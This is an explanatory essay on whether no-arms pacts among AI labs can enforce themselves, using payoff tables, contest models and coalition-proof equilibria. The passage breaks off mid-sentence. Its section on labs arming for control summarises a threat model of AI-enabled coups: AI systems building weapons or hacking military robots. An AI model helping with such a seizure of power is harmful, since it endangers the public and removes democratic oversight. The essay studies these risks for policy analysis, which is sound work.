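# Whether arms-restraint agreements among AI labs enforce themselves when labs can defect and model weights can be stolen

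## What would AI labs agree not to build, and when does an agreement enforce itself?

An arms-restraint agreement among AI labs, or pact, would be a promise not to arm, made by competing companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or xAI. Arming means building AI capabilities meant to defeat or coerce others, for the lab's own use or for a customer. Labs could plausibly want a pact, since each might prefer a world in which nobody arms to one in which everybody does. Keeping it is harder, because the natural enforcer is a government, and a government may be the customer that wants the weapons. If no court or police force will hold the labs to their word, the pact has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each lab keeps it because it would not benefit from breaking it.

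Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Much of the game theory on AI restraint concerns the superpowers. Its methods also apply to companies, though its conclusions may not hold for them.

### One model for civil and military work

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model does its tasks well. Anyone who copies the file containing the weights and has enough computer chips can run the model without repeating the training.

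The same model weights can serve civil and military ends. In 2026 Anthropic declined to release a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The company said the model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker with the same model could have used it to find such flaws and break in. *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (Reason, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave access only to a consortium of companies and organisations, most of which build or maintain critical software, so that they could patch the flaws first.

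So a pact would have to restrict what labs do with a model, since it can hardly ban a type of model. It would have to ban things such as training a model for attacks, connecting it to weapons, or selling access to people who will do either. Labs have trouble defining such limits even for themselves. Shoker, in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, finds the companies' rules on military use vague and prone to change, and thinks they are deliberately vague to keep the leadership's options open. If a pact were worded the same way, each lab could do a good deal of military work and still claim to have complied.

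### Control or a contract

A lab might arm to take control. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could do this. AI systems could develop autonomous weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle, or hack into the robots and autonomous systems that a state's military already uses. A fraction of the forces might be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. Every other armed lab would be an obstacle to a lab that arms for this reason.

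It is far more ordinary for a lab to compete for a state's contract to build military systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that arms manufacturers and defence contractors are already forming partnerships with AI companies. Rivals can move quickly. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said that it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns, and supplying a classified network is not the same as building a weapon. A lab that refuses such work can expect a rival to take it, so the lab loses the sale and may not prevent the weapon.

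Most published models study agreements to slow or halt AI development in general, rather than agreements to restrain arms. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting how large training runs can be and which kinds of risky research are allowed, while people could go on using today's safe AI products. Most of these models focus on the danger of losing control over an AI system, which would hurt the developer along with everyone else, whereas a weapon that works as intended hurts the other side. Results about slowing down therefore need checking before anyone applies them to arms.

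### Two payoff tables

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. A pact can enforce itself only if everyone keeping it is a Nash equilibrium. Whether it is depends on the payoffs, and two small tables show that a small change in them can change the answer.

Take two labs, A and B. Each either keeps the pact or arms. Every cell gives A's payoff and then B's, and the numbers are only illustrations. Here is a prisoner's dilemma:

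| | Lab B keeps the pact | Lab B arms |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A keeps the pact | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A arms | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the pact, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by keeping it. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by keeping the pact. A does better by arming whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Mutual arming is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both kept the pact.

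If a lab that arms against a rival that keeps the agreement gets 2 instead of 4, and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* uses these payoffs for it.

| | Lab B keeps the pact | Lab B arms |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A keeps the pact | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Lab A arms | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

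Arming is still A's best response if B arms, but A now does better to keep the pact if B keeps it. There are now two Nash equilibria, one where both labs keep the pact and one where both arm, and both labs prefer the first. But a lab that doubts its rival will keep the pact may still arm. If A thinks that B will keep the pact with probability *q*, keeping it brings A an average of 3*q*, while arming brings 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. A therefore keeps the pact if *q* is above one half.

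What a pact needs depends on which payoff table applies. In a trust dilemma, the labs need assurance, which can come from inspections, openness or anything else that raises *q*. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, assurance is useless, because a lab does better by arming even if it knows for certain that its rival will hold back. Only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for arming, would help.

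### Which table fits?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a detailed case that states racing to superintelligence face a trust dilemma. It defines superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks, and accepts the racers' premise that whoever builds it first gains a decisive military advantage. If so, a nuclear-armed rival has reason to attack the project before it succeeds, or to steal its results. A system able to overwhelm any army could also destroy its builder if control fails, and the sudden leap in capability that would give such an advantage leaves little time to learn how to control it. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enormous power, perhaps more than a liberal democracy could survive. Because of these dangers, the paper argues, a state would prefer to hold back if it trusted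 its rival to do the same.

They add that verification can be far from perfect, because the confidence a state needs falls as mutual restraint becomes more valuable relative to a race. In the table above, if the payoff for mutual restraint rises from 3 to 10, A needs to be only about 11% sure that B will keep the pact. But the needed confidence also depends on how badly A fares if it keeps the pact and B arms. If that payoff drops from 0 to −8 while the payoff for mutual restraint stays at 3, the game is still a trust dilemma, but A must be 90% sure. The case for weak verification is therefore strongest when a race would be nearly as ruinous for A as keeping the pact while B arms.

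*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), starts from the prisoner's dilemma. In a single round between the United States and China, mutual cooperation yields the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that come from breakthroughs in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks. Each addition sharpens the competition. Conditions for cooperation can appear once the model includes accumulating risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. Root starts from a different payoff table than Katzke and Futerman, but both papers rely on a shared danger to make restraint worthwhile.

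An earlier RAND report gives an algebraic condition for which table applies. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives a smaller *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added risk. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, so it gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *c* and a trust dilemma if *c* is larger. For example, if *x* is 0.3 and *A* − *B* is 10, the gain is 2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is 1 and a trust dilemma when *c* is 3.

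In two quite different models, the level of risk determines whether racing, restraint or both are equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking firms that choose their speed of development at every moment. The risk of a shared disaster grows as the leading firm's development gets further ahead of safety. Racing is the only equilibrium at low risk, both racing and restraint are equilibria at middling risk, and racing is no longer an equilibrium at high risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds the same three bands in a game where each side always plays safe or always plays unsafe. Unsafe play is the only equilibrium when the maximum risk is below about 0.515, and safe play is the only equilibrium when it is above about 0.921.

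*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states considering a moratorium on superintelligence. Under some conditions, the front-runner prefers to pause while the laggard prefers to race because it sees a small chance to overtake. Neither table above can show this asymmetry. Labs are also unequal, and a pact that suits the leader may not suit the lab in fourth place.

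In all of this work, restraint is worthwhile because racing risks a disaster that would also hit the racer. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the simplest version. A side that builds superintelligence alone gains *W* if it keeps control and loses *D* if it does not, while mutual restraint is worth zero. If one side holds back, the other does better by holding back too once the probability of losing control exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 10% for someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as victory is good. It does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race.

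The same post treats building nuclear weapons as a prisoner's dilemma, an example closer to a lab's arms. Building lowers a side's payoff by 1, but a side that builds alone takes 2 from the other. It therefore gains 1, compared with 0 if both sides hold back, and no shared accident reduces that gain. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also gets a prisoner's dilemma, by assuming that each side values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so whoever pauses alone loses ground. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that the pro-racing view has the form of a prisoner's dilemma but disputes that view, arguing that racing raises several risks, may bring less than its advocates expect, and makes opponents more likely to race.

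Whether an arms agreement faces a trust dilemma, then, has to be established case by case. Even Katzke and Futerman expect arms control for AI in general to fail. They draw on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who hold that control works best when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology is not integrated throughout the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would probably meet both conditions and general-purpose AI meets neither. An arms pact among labs would have to police general-purpose AI. It might still hold if arming takes a lot of resources and the other labs respond strongly enough to cancel the gain. Contest models, in which rivals spend resources to raise their chance of winning a prize, quantify that possibility.

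### Is breakout too easy?

In *the free world must prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called any arms control around superintelligence "extremely unstable" because "breakout" is too easy. He argued that a lead of months could be decisive, so each side is tempted to sprint and fears that the other will. He compared this with nuclear treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s but kept thousands of warheads each, so a secret crash programme could not have overturned the balance. If both had cut to zero, such a programme could have given one side total superiority.

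The comparison counts against the labs' pact, which is like a zero-warhead treaty in that no lab keeps an arsenal that could absorb a surprise. Still, Aschenbrenner assumes that a short lead wins everything. If the labs that keep the agreement can catch up before the lead becomes decisive, a lab gains much less by breaking out. His argument also fits labs that arm to gain control far better than labs that arm to win a contract, since a rival's head start on a contract may mean little more than a lost sale.

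Katja Grace doubts that coordination is as hard as people say. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), she points out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all call AI a huge danger while their companies race to build it. She asks what would stop the four from pausing together if they talked and decided to, and suggests they could persuade the other people they need and work out verification and policing. She asks much the same about the leader of China. Her short post concerns dangerous AI in general and raises questions rather than offering a model. It is a fair challenge to the claim that labs could never reach an agreement, and by September 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, Amodei had called for slowing the frontier and the other three had voiced support. Such contact might be most of what the labs need in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma each would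 still have the same reason to arm.

### Three ways to break the pact

Both payoff tables cover only the most obvious breach, in which one lab arms while all the others keep their word. In a pact of four labs, two might arm together, pooling their models and chips, and both might gain even though either would have lost by arming alone. A Nash equilibrium does not rule this out. Coalition-proofness, a stricter standard from game theory, requires that no group can gain from a joint breach that its own members would have no incentive to betray.

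The pact must also survive theft. A thief who copies a lab's weights is not a party to the agreement and may not be deterred by it. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China could easily infiltrate American labs, and Katzke and Futerman expect that capable states could steal weights despite strict security and close a gap at very little cost. The possibility of theft also changes the labs' own incentives, since any weapon a lab builds may end up with whoever steals the weights, and even a lab that builds none may one day face a stolen copy of a rival's.

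## When does one lab gain by arming alone?

Whether a lab gains by breaking the pact depends on how much its arms improve its chance of winning and on how others respond. Economists describe the link between spending and winning with a contest success function. Gordon Tullock proposed the best-known one to study how interest groups compete for government favours. In his version, a contestant's chance of winning is its own spending divided by total spending. If one lab spends 30 on arms and three others spend 10 each, the first lab's chance of winning is 30/60, or one half. All four pay for their arms whether they win or lose.

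Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that wars, elections, strikes and lawsuits have the same structure. In the general version of Tullock's formula, a contestant's chance of winning is their spending raised to a power *m*, divided by the sum of every contestant's spending raised to *m*. A larger *m* makes a small lead more decisive, and the bigger spender's chance of winning approaches 100% as *m* grows. The calculations below use *m* = 1 unless otherwise noted.

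In 1996 the economist Stergios Skaperdas derived Tullock's formula from a few axioms, which Yu (2025) restates in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*. Spending more must raise a contestant's chance of winning, and contestants who spend the same must have the same chance. The odds between two contestants must not depend on who else takes part. Finally, multiplying everyone's spending by the same number must leave their chances unchanged, and this requirement causes most of the trouble for a pact. With three or more contestants, only Tullock's formula, for some value of *m*, satisfies all the axioms.

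### Four labs and a prize of 100

Suppose *n* equal labs want a prize worth *V*, such as control or a set of military contracts. If nobody arms, each gets an equal share, *V*/*n*. In the running example there are four labs and *V* is 100, so each gets 25 under the pact. These numbers are invented to illustrate the theory and are not estimates about real labs.

Without a pact, each lab chooses how much to spend on arms. A lab that spends *x* when all labs together spend *X* wins the prize *V* with probability *x*/*X*, so on average it gets *Vx*/*X* − *x*. One more unit of arms raises its chance by (*X* − *x*)/*X*². The lab keeps adding arms until this increase, multiplied by *V*, equals the unit's cost of 1. Since the *n* labs are alike, *X* = *nx*, and the condition becomes *V*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*x*) = 1. In equilibrium, each lab spends (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*² and keeps *V*/*n*² on average.

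With four labs, each spends 18.75 and keeps 6.25. Together they spend 75 of the 100, and each has the same one-in-four chance it would have had if nobody had armed, so all four prefer the pact.

### Why a bare promise fails

The labs would still break the agreement. If three labs are unarmed and cannot respond, the fourth can spend one unit on arms, win with certainty and keep 99. Spending a hundredth of a unit would also guarantee the win. Hirshleifer proves for two contestants that mutual disarmament is never an equilibrium under Tullock's formula, because the smallest amount of arms raises a contestant's chance of winning from one half to certainty. The same argument works for any number of labs. The result follows from the requirement that only relative spending matters, which makes one dollar against nothing as decisive as a billion.

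This is the simplest form of the zero-warhead problem, and it rests on an unrealistic assumption. A lab that secretly built one small weapon could not take over a country, because armies already exist. Its rivals would also respond once they noticed. Either fact can sustain the pact, under conditions the example specifies.

### A standing force

Suppose an army of strength *b* fights any lab that arms, and the army wins unless the lab outspends it. A lab must then spend at least *b* to take the prize, which leaves it with at most *V* − *b*. A lab that keeps the pact gets *V*/*n*, so it gains nothing by arming if *b* ≥ *V*(1 − 1/*n*). In the four-lab example, the army needs a strength of at least 75.

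Suppose instead that the outcome is less certain, and a lab that spends *x* beats the army with probability *x*/(*x* + *b*), as in Tullock's formula. If a lab that loses still keeps its 25, the army again needs a strength of 75. Victory would bring the lab an extra 75, and its first unit of arms raises its chance of victory by 1/*b*, so arming brings no net gain if *b* is at least 75. If a lab that loses also forfeits its share, it risks its 25 as well as what it spends on arms. An army of *V*(1 − 1/√*n*)², or 25, is then enough to deter it, a third of the strength needed when the loser keeps its share.

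The force can come from a lab's ordinary security rather than an army. Yu replaces the requirement about multiplying everybody's spending with a weaker one, which applies only to the strength that contestants buy. The resulting formula gives each contestant a constant strength *b* even if it spends nothing. In Yu's example, three contestants each have a constant strength of 1 and spend 2, 1 and 0. They win with probabilities of one half, one third and one sixth, so even the one that spends nothing can win. For the four labs, this means the pact can hold if each lab's ordinary security is worth at least 18.75 in a fight, which is the amount each would have spent on arms without a pact.

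But a standing force may not keep its strength against a lab that arms with AI. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models cyberattack and cyberdefence as a Tullock contest in which the attacker's AI both strengthens its attacks and makes existing defences less effective. If defences hold up well, a moderate investment by the defender makes AI attacks unprofitable, and the attacker does best by investing nothing. If defences erode quickly, both sides invest heavily and reach a costly stalemate. An army strong enough to deter a lab today may therefore be too weak once the lab's models can find its weaknesses. Deterrence also requires commanders who are willing to fight a lab that may be supplying them.

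### A response from the other labs

The labs that keep the pact could arm against the lab that breaks it. To cover larger breaches with the same formula, suppose a bloc of *k* labs breaks the pact and the other *n* − *k* respond together. (Blocs of two or more raise problems of their own, which the next section takes up.) Each side acts as one contestant and wants the whole prize. It develops its arms once, as software, and runs them on every member's chips, so its strength is its spending multiplied by its number of labs. The bloc's arms are also *a* times as effective per lab, because it started earlier or has a better model. This multiplier *a* is the bloc's head start. (Yu uses the word "headstart" for the constant *b* instead.)

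If the bloc spends *x* and the responders spend *y*, their strengths are *akx* and (*n* − *k*)*y*. Dividing both by *n* − *k* gives the bloc a chance of *hx*/(*hx* + *y*), where *h* = *ak*/(*n* − *k*) is the bloc's relative strength when both sides spend the same. Each side adds arms until another unit brings in exactly what it costs:

- for the bloc, *Vhy*/(*hx* + *y*)² = 1
- for the responders, *Vhx*/(*hx* + *y*)² = 1

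Both conditions can hold only if *x* = *y*. The bloc therefore wins with probability *h*/(1 + *h*), and each side spends *Vh*/(1 + *h*)². The bloc's expected winnings minus its spending equal *V*(*h*/(1 + *h*))².

For a lone lab, *h* is *a*/(*n* − 1). The lab does not gain by arming if *V*(*h*/(1 + *h*))² is at most *V*/*n*, which means *h*/(1 + *h*) is at most 1/√*n*. This simplifies to *a* ≤ 1 + √*n*.

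With four labs, the threat of a response deters a lone lab whose head start is 3 or less. At 3, the lab is as strong as its three rivals combined. Its even chance at the prize is worth 50 and it spends 25, which leaves it with 25, the same as under the pact. With a head start of 2.2, it wins 42% of the time, spends 24.4 and nets 17.9 on average, so it does better by keeping the pact. With a head start of 4, it would net 32.7 on average, so it would break the pact.

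So a lab could have arms more than twice as effective as its rivals' and still lose by using them. This is encouraging, but it depends on several generous assumptions. It assumes that the labs are equal and that each further unit of arms costs the same as the last. It also assumes that the three responders all join in at once, pool their efforts, and restore the pact among themselves after winning, so that each gets a third of the prize. The table continues the four-lab illustration, showing what happens when one of these assumptions fails.

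| After the breach | Average payoff of a lone lab with *a* = 2.2 | Largest head start at which it keeps the pact |
|---|---|---|
| All three respond together and share the prize | 17.9 | 3 |
| Only two respond, and they share the prize | 27.4 | 2 |
| All three respond together, but the cost of arms rises with the square of the amount | 30.1 | 1.73 |
| All three respond, each for itself | 36.6 | 1.67 |
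| All three respond together, then fight one another for the prize | 47.3 | 1 |

In every row but the top one, a lab with a head start of 2.2 does better by breaking the pact.

Whether the responders restore the pact after winning matters most. If they expect to fight one another instead, each expects to keep only 11.1 of the prize. Victory is then worth 33.3 to the three of them together instead of 100, so they arm less for the first fight. Rising costs hold down spending on both sides, so a fight wastes less of the prize and the lab that starts it keeps more.

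The three responders also can't count on each other to fight. If all three fight the lab with a head start of 2.2, each gets 11.1 on average, compared with nothing if they surrender. But a responder that stays out would get 12.6 if it still received a third of the prize whenever the other two won, so it would rather let them fight. To prevent this, the responders would have to deny a share to any lab that stays out, and that lab would have to believe they would do so.

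Adding labs makes a lone breach less attractive only if the responders pool their efforts. With nine labs, a pooled response deters head starts up to 4. If each responder arms for itself, the response deters only head starts of *a* ≤ (*n* + √*n* − 1)/(*n* − 1), a limit that falls from 1.67 with four labs to about 1.4 with nine.

If the labs are unequal, a lab in fourth place may expect only 10 of the 100 under the pact, and would then gain by arming with any head start above about 1.4. Such a lab has the least to lose by breaking the pact, though it may also be the least likely to have a head start.

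Rivals must also respond quickly, because a lab that arms in secret for several months effectively gains a larger head start. Whether rivals can detect a breach in time is a separate question. The pact therefore holds against a single lab's defection if that lab's head start is modest and its rivals respond quickly and together.

### Does the winner have to take everything?

In the model so far, a lab that fights and loses gets none of the prize. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) likewise describes Tullock's model as a contest with one winner. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) uses the same formula to divide the prize in proportion to spending, which may suit military contracts better, since a government can split them among several suppliers. The two readings are equivalent for a lab that cares only about its average payoff, because a 40% chance of winning 100 is worth the same to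 it as a certain 40. Splitting the contracts this way would not make a bare promise enforce itself either, because a lab that arms slightly while its rivals stay unarmed would still get all of them.

How much a lab gains by arming alone depends on whether unarmed labs keep something. Hirshleifer argues that the losers of a conflict often do, because they have refuges, the victor tires, and finding and seizing all the spoils takes a lot of resources. He proposes a formula in which the outcome depends on the difference between two sides' arms instead of their ratio. With arms *C*₁ and *C*₂, the first side wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(*k*(*C*₂ − *C*₁))), where *k* measures how decisive a lead of a given size is. Under this formula, a side with no arms has some chance against any opponent.

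Under this formula, unarmed peace can be an equilibrium. In Hirshleifer's example, the prize is 100 and *k* is 0.04. One more unit of arms costs 1 and raises a side's chance of winning by at most one percentage point, which is worth at most 1. So neither side gains by arming, and each keeps 50. The same reasoning works for four labs, so with these numbers a bare promise would hold with no army and no response. But if *k* is 0.08, a lab facing three unarmed rivals can spend about 36 and keep about 50, twice what it gets under the pact.

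A bare promise is therefore safest when a modest lead in arms achieves little. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) analyses the difference model in full and finds that better weapons are an important cause of conflict and less often help to resolve it. Much of the worry about military AI is that a small lead could decide everything, which corresponds to a large *k* in Hirshleifer's formula.

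The formula can also lead one side not to arm at all. If the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, Hirshleifer finds that the first spends about 66 and wins with probability 93%, while the second spends nothing. If one lab wanted military dominance far more than its rivals did, the rivals might prefer to give up rather than arm in response.

Conflict can also destroy part of the prize. In *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo*, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021) model two countries that each divide their resources between weapons and consumption. Part of each country's output is safe from seizure, and war may destroy some output. If war destroys nothing and at least some output can be seized, unarmed peace is never an equilibrium. If war is destructive enough and the countries have similar resources, peace can hold. The poorer country is more likely to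 attack, much like the lab in fourth place.

By the paper's payoff formula, a pact between two equal countries with no safe output holds only if war would destroy at least half of everything. If half of each country's output is safe, war must destroy at least a third. In the four-lab example, a lab that could seize the whole prize unopposed would keep the pact only if seizing it would destroy at least three quarters of it. A fight for control might destroy that much, but winning a contract destroys nothing.

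The assumption that the winner takes everything matters much less for a pact that the other labs will defend than for a bare promise, where it is crucial. Suppose half of the prize is safe and a lab fights only for the rest. It then stands to gain and lose half as much, so a pooled response still deters a lone lab with a head start of up to 3. If the fight destroys a quarter of the prize, the limit rises to about 4.1.

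Garfinkel and Syropoulos cite a count in which 26 of 196 countries, including Costa Rica and Iceland, have no army. Seven of the 26 have a treaty under which another country protects them, which amounts to having a standing force on call.

### Contest models of AI labs

Researchers have used contests to model AI races for about a decade, but they have modelled the speed of development rather than arms. In the 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises, developers choose how much safety to give up for speed, and the one with the highest score wins outright. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) uses an all-pay contest, in which no contestant can recover the effort it spends, whether it wins or loses.

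*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed numbers for labs. In its model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The labs race through a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any lab wipes out every lab's stake.

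Gan uses Hirshleifer's difference formula with arrival dates in place of arms. He sets it so that a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other then wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. Finishing first is therefore far from guaranteeing the prize, even in a model where the contest drives most of the race.

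To see what drives the race, Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab accepts it. If the three labs followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, a reduction of 0.25% in the total hazard would be enough. A lab that is racing demands 8.3%, which is 33 times as much. Gan divides this figure into three parts:

- 0.25% because a later payoff is worth less
- 0.5% because each lab counts only its own third of the hazard that its speed adds
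- 7.5% because delay gives rivals a better chance at the prize

In the model, racing labs use half of their computing power for capability research, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they use 0.06%, take 69 months and have a 6% chance of catastrophe.

The share of this gap in catastrophe risk that the contest explains depends on the order of the calculation. It is 91% if Gan removes the contest first, and 39% if he first makes each lab count all of the hazard it adds. The average is 65%. When he assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, the three figures fall to 69%, 20% and 44%.

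These numbers come from a scenario, not from measurements of the industry. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He chose how strongly the contest rewards speed so that racing labs would spend half of their computing power on research. He acknowledges that the contest accounts for much of the 8.3% mostly because of that choice. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no reward for speed makes the model match that 50% share. He also cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates of the general risk are 5% to 10%, but he expects the risk in a full-speed takeoff to be higher.

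In the model, one lab slowing down alone reduces the chance of catastrophe only about a quarter as much as the common rule does. If one lab slows to the rule's pace, its two rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35% of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A voluntary promise by all three labs to slow down would not hold, since each would gain by speeding up again.

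Each lab races harder when there are more labs. A racing lab would accept a month's delay only if it reduced the hazard by at least 5% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the industry's fixed pool of resources, they put a larger part of it into speed, and the risk of doom rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. They do so because, as Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

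Tullock's formula also implies that a pact is more valuable when there are more labs. Without one, two labs together spend half the prize's value on arms, four spend three quarters and ten spend 90%. However, having more labs makes a lone breach less attractive only if the others respond together.

The two models differ on whether rivals slow down when one firm does. According to UChicago News, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that rivals should slow down if a firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer pace. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too if the prize is large compared with what each lab has anyway, and by speeding up if the prize is comparatively small.

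In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show why it matters that firms can see and respond to each other's decisions to stop. As in their *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms race under the risk of a shared disaster. If each sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the added risk from a little more progress would outweigh the added profit, even if its rival stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop as well. Fudenberg and Koh add that the argument extends to more than two firms.

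A racing lab has some reason to slow down even if nobody punishes it, because the labs share a danger. Without that danger, a lab in Gan's model would always gain by going faster, since it would improve its chance at the prize and collect its payoff sooner. A pact on arms lacks this shared danger, so only the army or the other labs can make it unprofitable for one lab to break the pact alone.

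## When would several labs break the agreement together?

In the four-lab example, a lone lab with a head start of 2.2 does better by keeping the agreement. It gets 25 if nobody arms but would net 17.9 by arming, because the other three would respond together. Two or three labs might still profit by pooling their models and chips and arming together.

Much of the game theory on AI restraint cannot address several labs breaking an agreement together because it has only two players. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms, and *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a technological leader and a laggard. The only group two players can form is both of them, and they gain nothing by jointly giving up a pact that already avoids all waste. No published paper appears to test a no-arms pact among AI labs against groups of defectors. The answer therefore has to come from general theory, research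 on alliances in other conflicts, and the four-lab example, whose numbers are invented.

### Why it is not enough to check one lab at a time

*Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) considers players who can discuss their plans freely but cannot make binding commitments. Any agreement they keep must be a Nash equilibrium, but a Nash equilibrium may still fail because players who can talk can also agree to break it together.

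*Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1996) gives a simple example. Three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise, player 3 wins two pennies and the others lose one each. Suppose players 1 and 2 choose heads and player 3 chooses tails. This is a Nash equilibrium, because if player 1 or 2 switches alone, the three still don't match, and player 3 is already winning. But if players 1 and 2 both switch to tails, they each win a penny instead of losing one.

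In 1959 the game theorist Robert Aumann proposed a test for joint defection called strong Nash equilibrium. An agreement passes if no group of players, from a single player to all of them, can change their choices together so that every member of the group gains.

The test can be too strict. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual arming is the only Nash equilibrium, but it isn't a strong one, since both labs would gain by disarming together. But if they agreed to disarm, each would immediately have a reason to arm again. Moreno and Wooders argue that a joint change should not count against an agreement if those making it would then have reason to break it.

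### Which joint betrayals count?

Bernheim and his co-authors therefore count only joint betrayals that would last. A coalition-proof equilibrium is a set of choices from which no group can gain by a joint change that would itself hold against further betrayal inside the group. The definition seems circular, but it works because each further betrayal involves a smaller group:

1. A single player's betrayal always counts if the player gains from it, because there is nobody left in the group to betray.
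2. A betrayal by two players counts if both gain and neither would then do better by changing its own choice again.
3. A betrayal by three players counts if all three gain and no one or two of them would then break away. A breakaway by two matters only if it passes the test in step 2.
4. Larger groups follow the same pattern, up to the group of all players.

Throughout, the players outside the group are assumed to stick to their original plans. A plan can include a response, such as "arm if anybody else arms", so the test still allows for retaliation.

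By this standard, mutual arming in the prisoner's dilemma is coalition-proof. Moreno and Wooders prove more generally that an outcome is coalition-proof if it is the only one left after players repeatedly rule out any choice that is worse than another whatever the others do. Private talks therefore do not help the labs escape mutual arming in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

A breach of the pact takes place in stages, however. Some labs arm, the others respond, one side wins, and the winners divide the prize. For games like this, Bernheim and his co-authors define a perfectly coalition-proof equilibrium, in which the plan must pass the test at every stage. A bloc can therefore count on sharing the prize peacefully only if its members would still do so after winning it. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1987) applies the two concepts to problems including competition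 among a few large firms and established firms' attempts to keep newcomers out.

Some games have no coalition-proof equilibrium at all. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) proves this with three players who divide five coins by majority vote. Whatever they agree, the two who expect the least can settle on a split that is better for both, and neither would then want to leave it. No agreement is stable when any majority can seize the prize and divide it as it likes. In the four-lab example, the losses from fighting might make a stable agreement possible.

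### Blocs of two and three

Suppose that *k* of the *n* labs break the pact together, and that the rest respond together. As before, a bloc's relative strength is *h* = *ak*/(*n* − *k*), and the bloc as a whole nets *V*(*h*/(1 + *h*))². Its members split this equally. Each would have had *V*/*n* under the pact, so the bloc gains nothing if *h*/(1 + *h*) is at most √(*k*/*n*). Substituting for *h* gives a simple rule: a bloc is deterred if

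*a* ≤ 1 + √(*n*/*k*).

The limit is lower for larger blocs. With four labs and a head start of 2.2, only a bloc of three gains:

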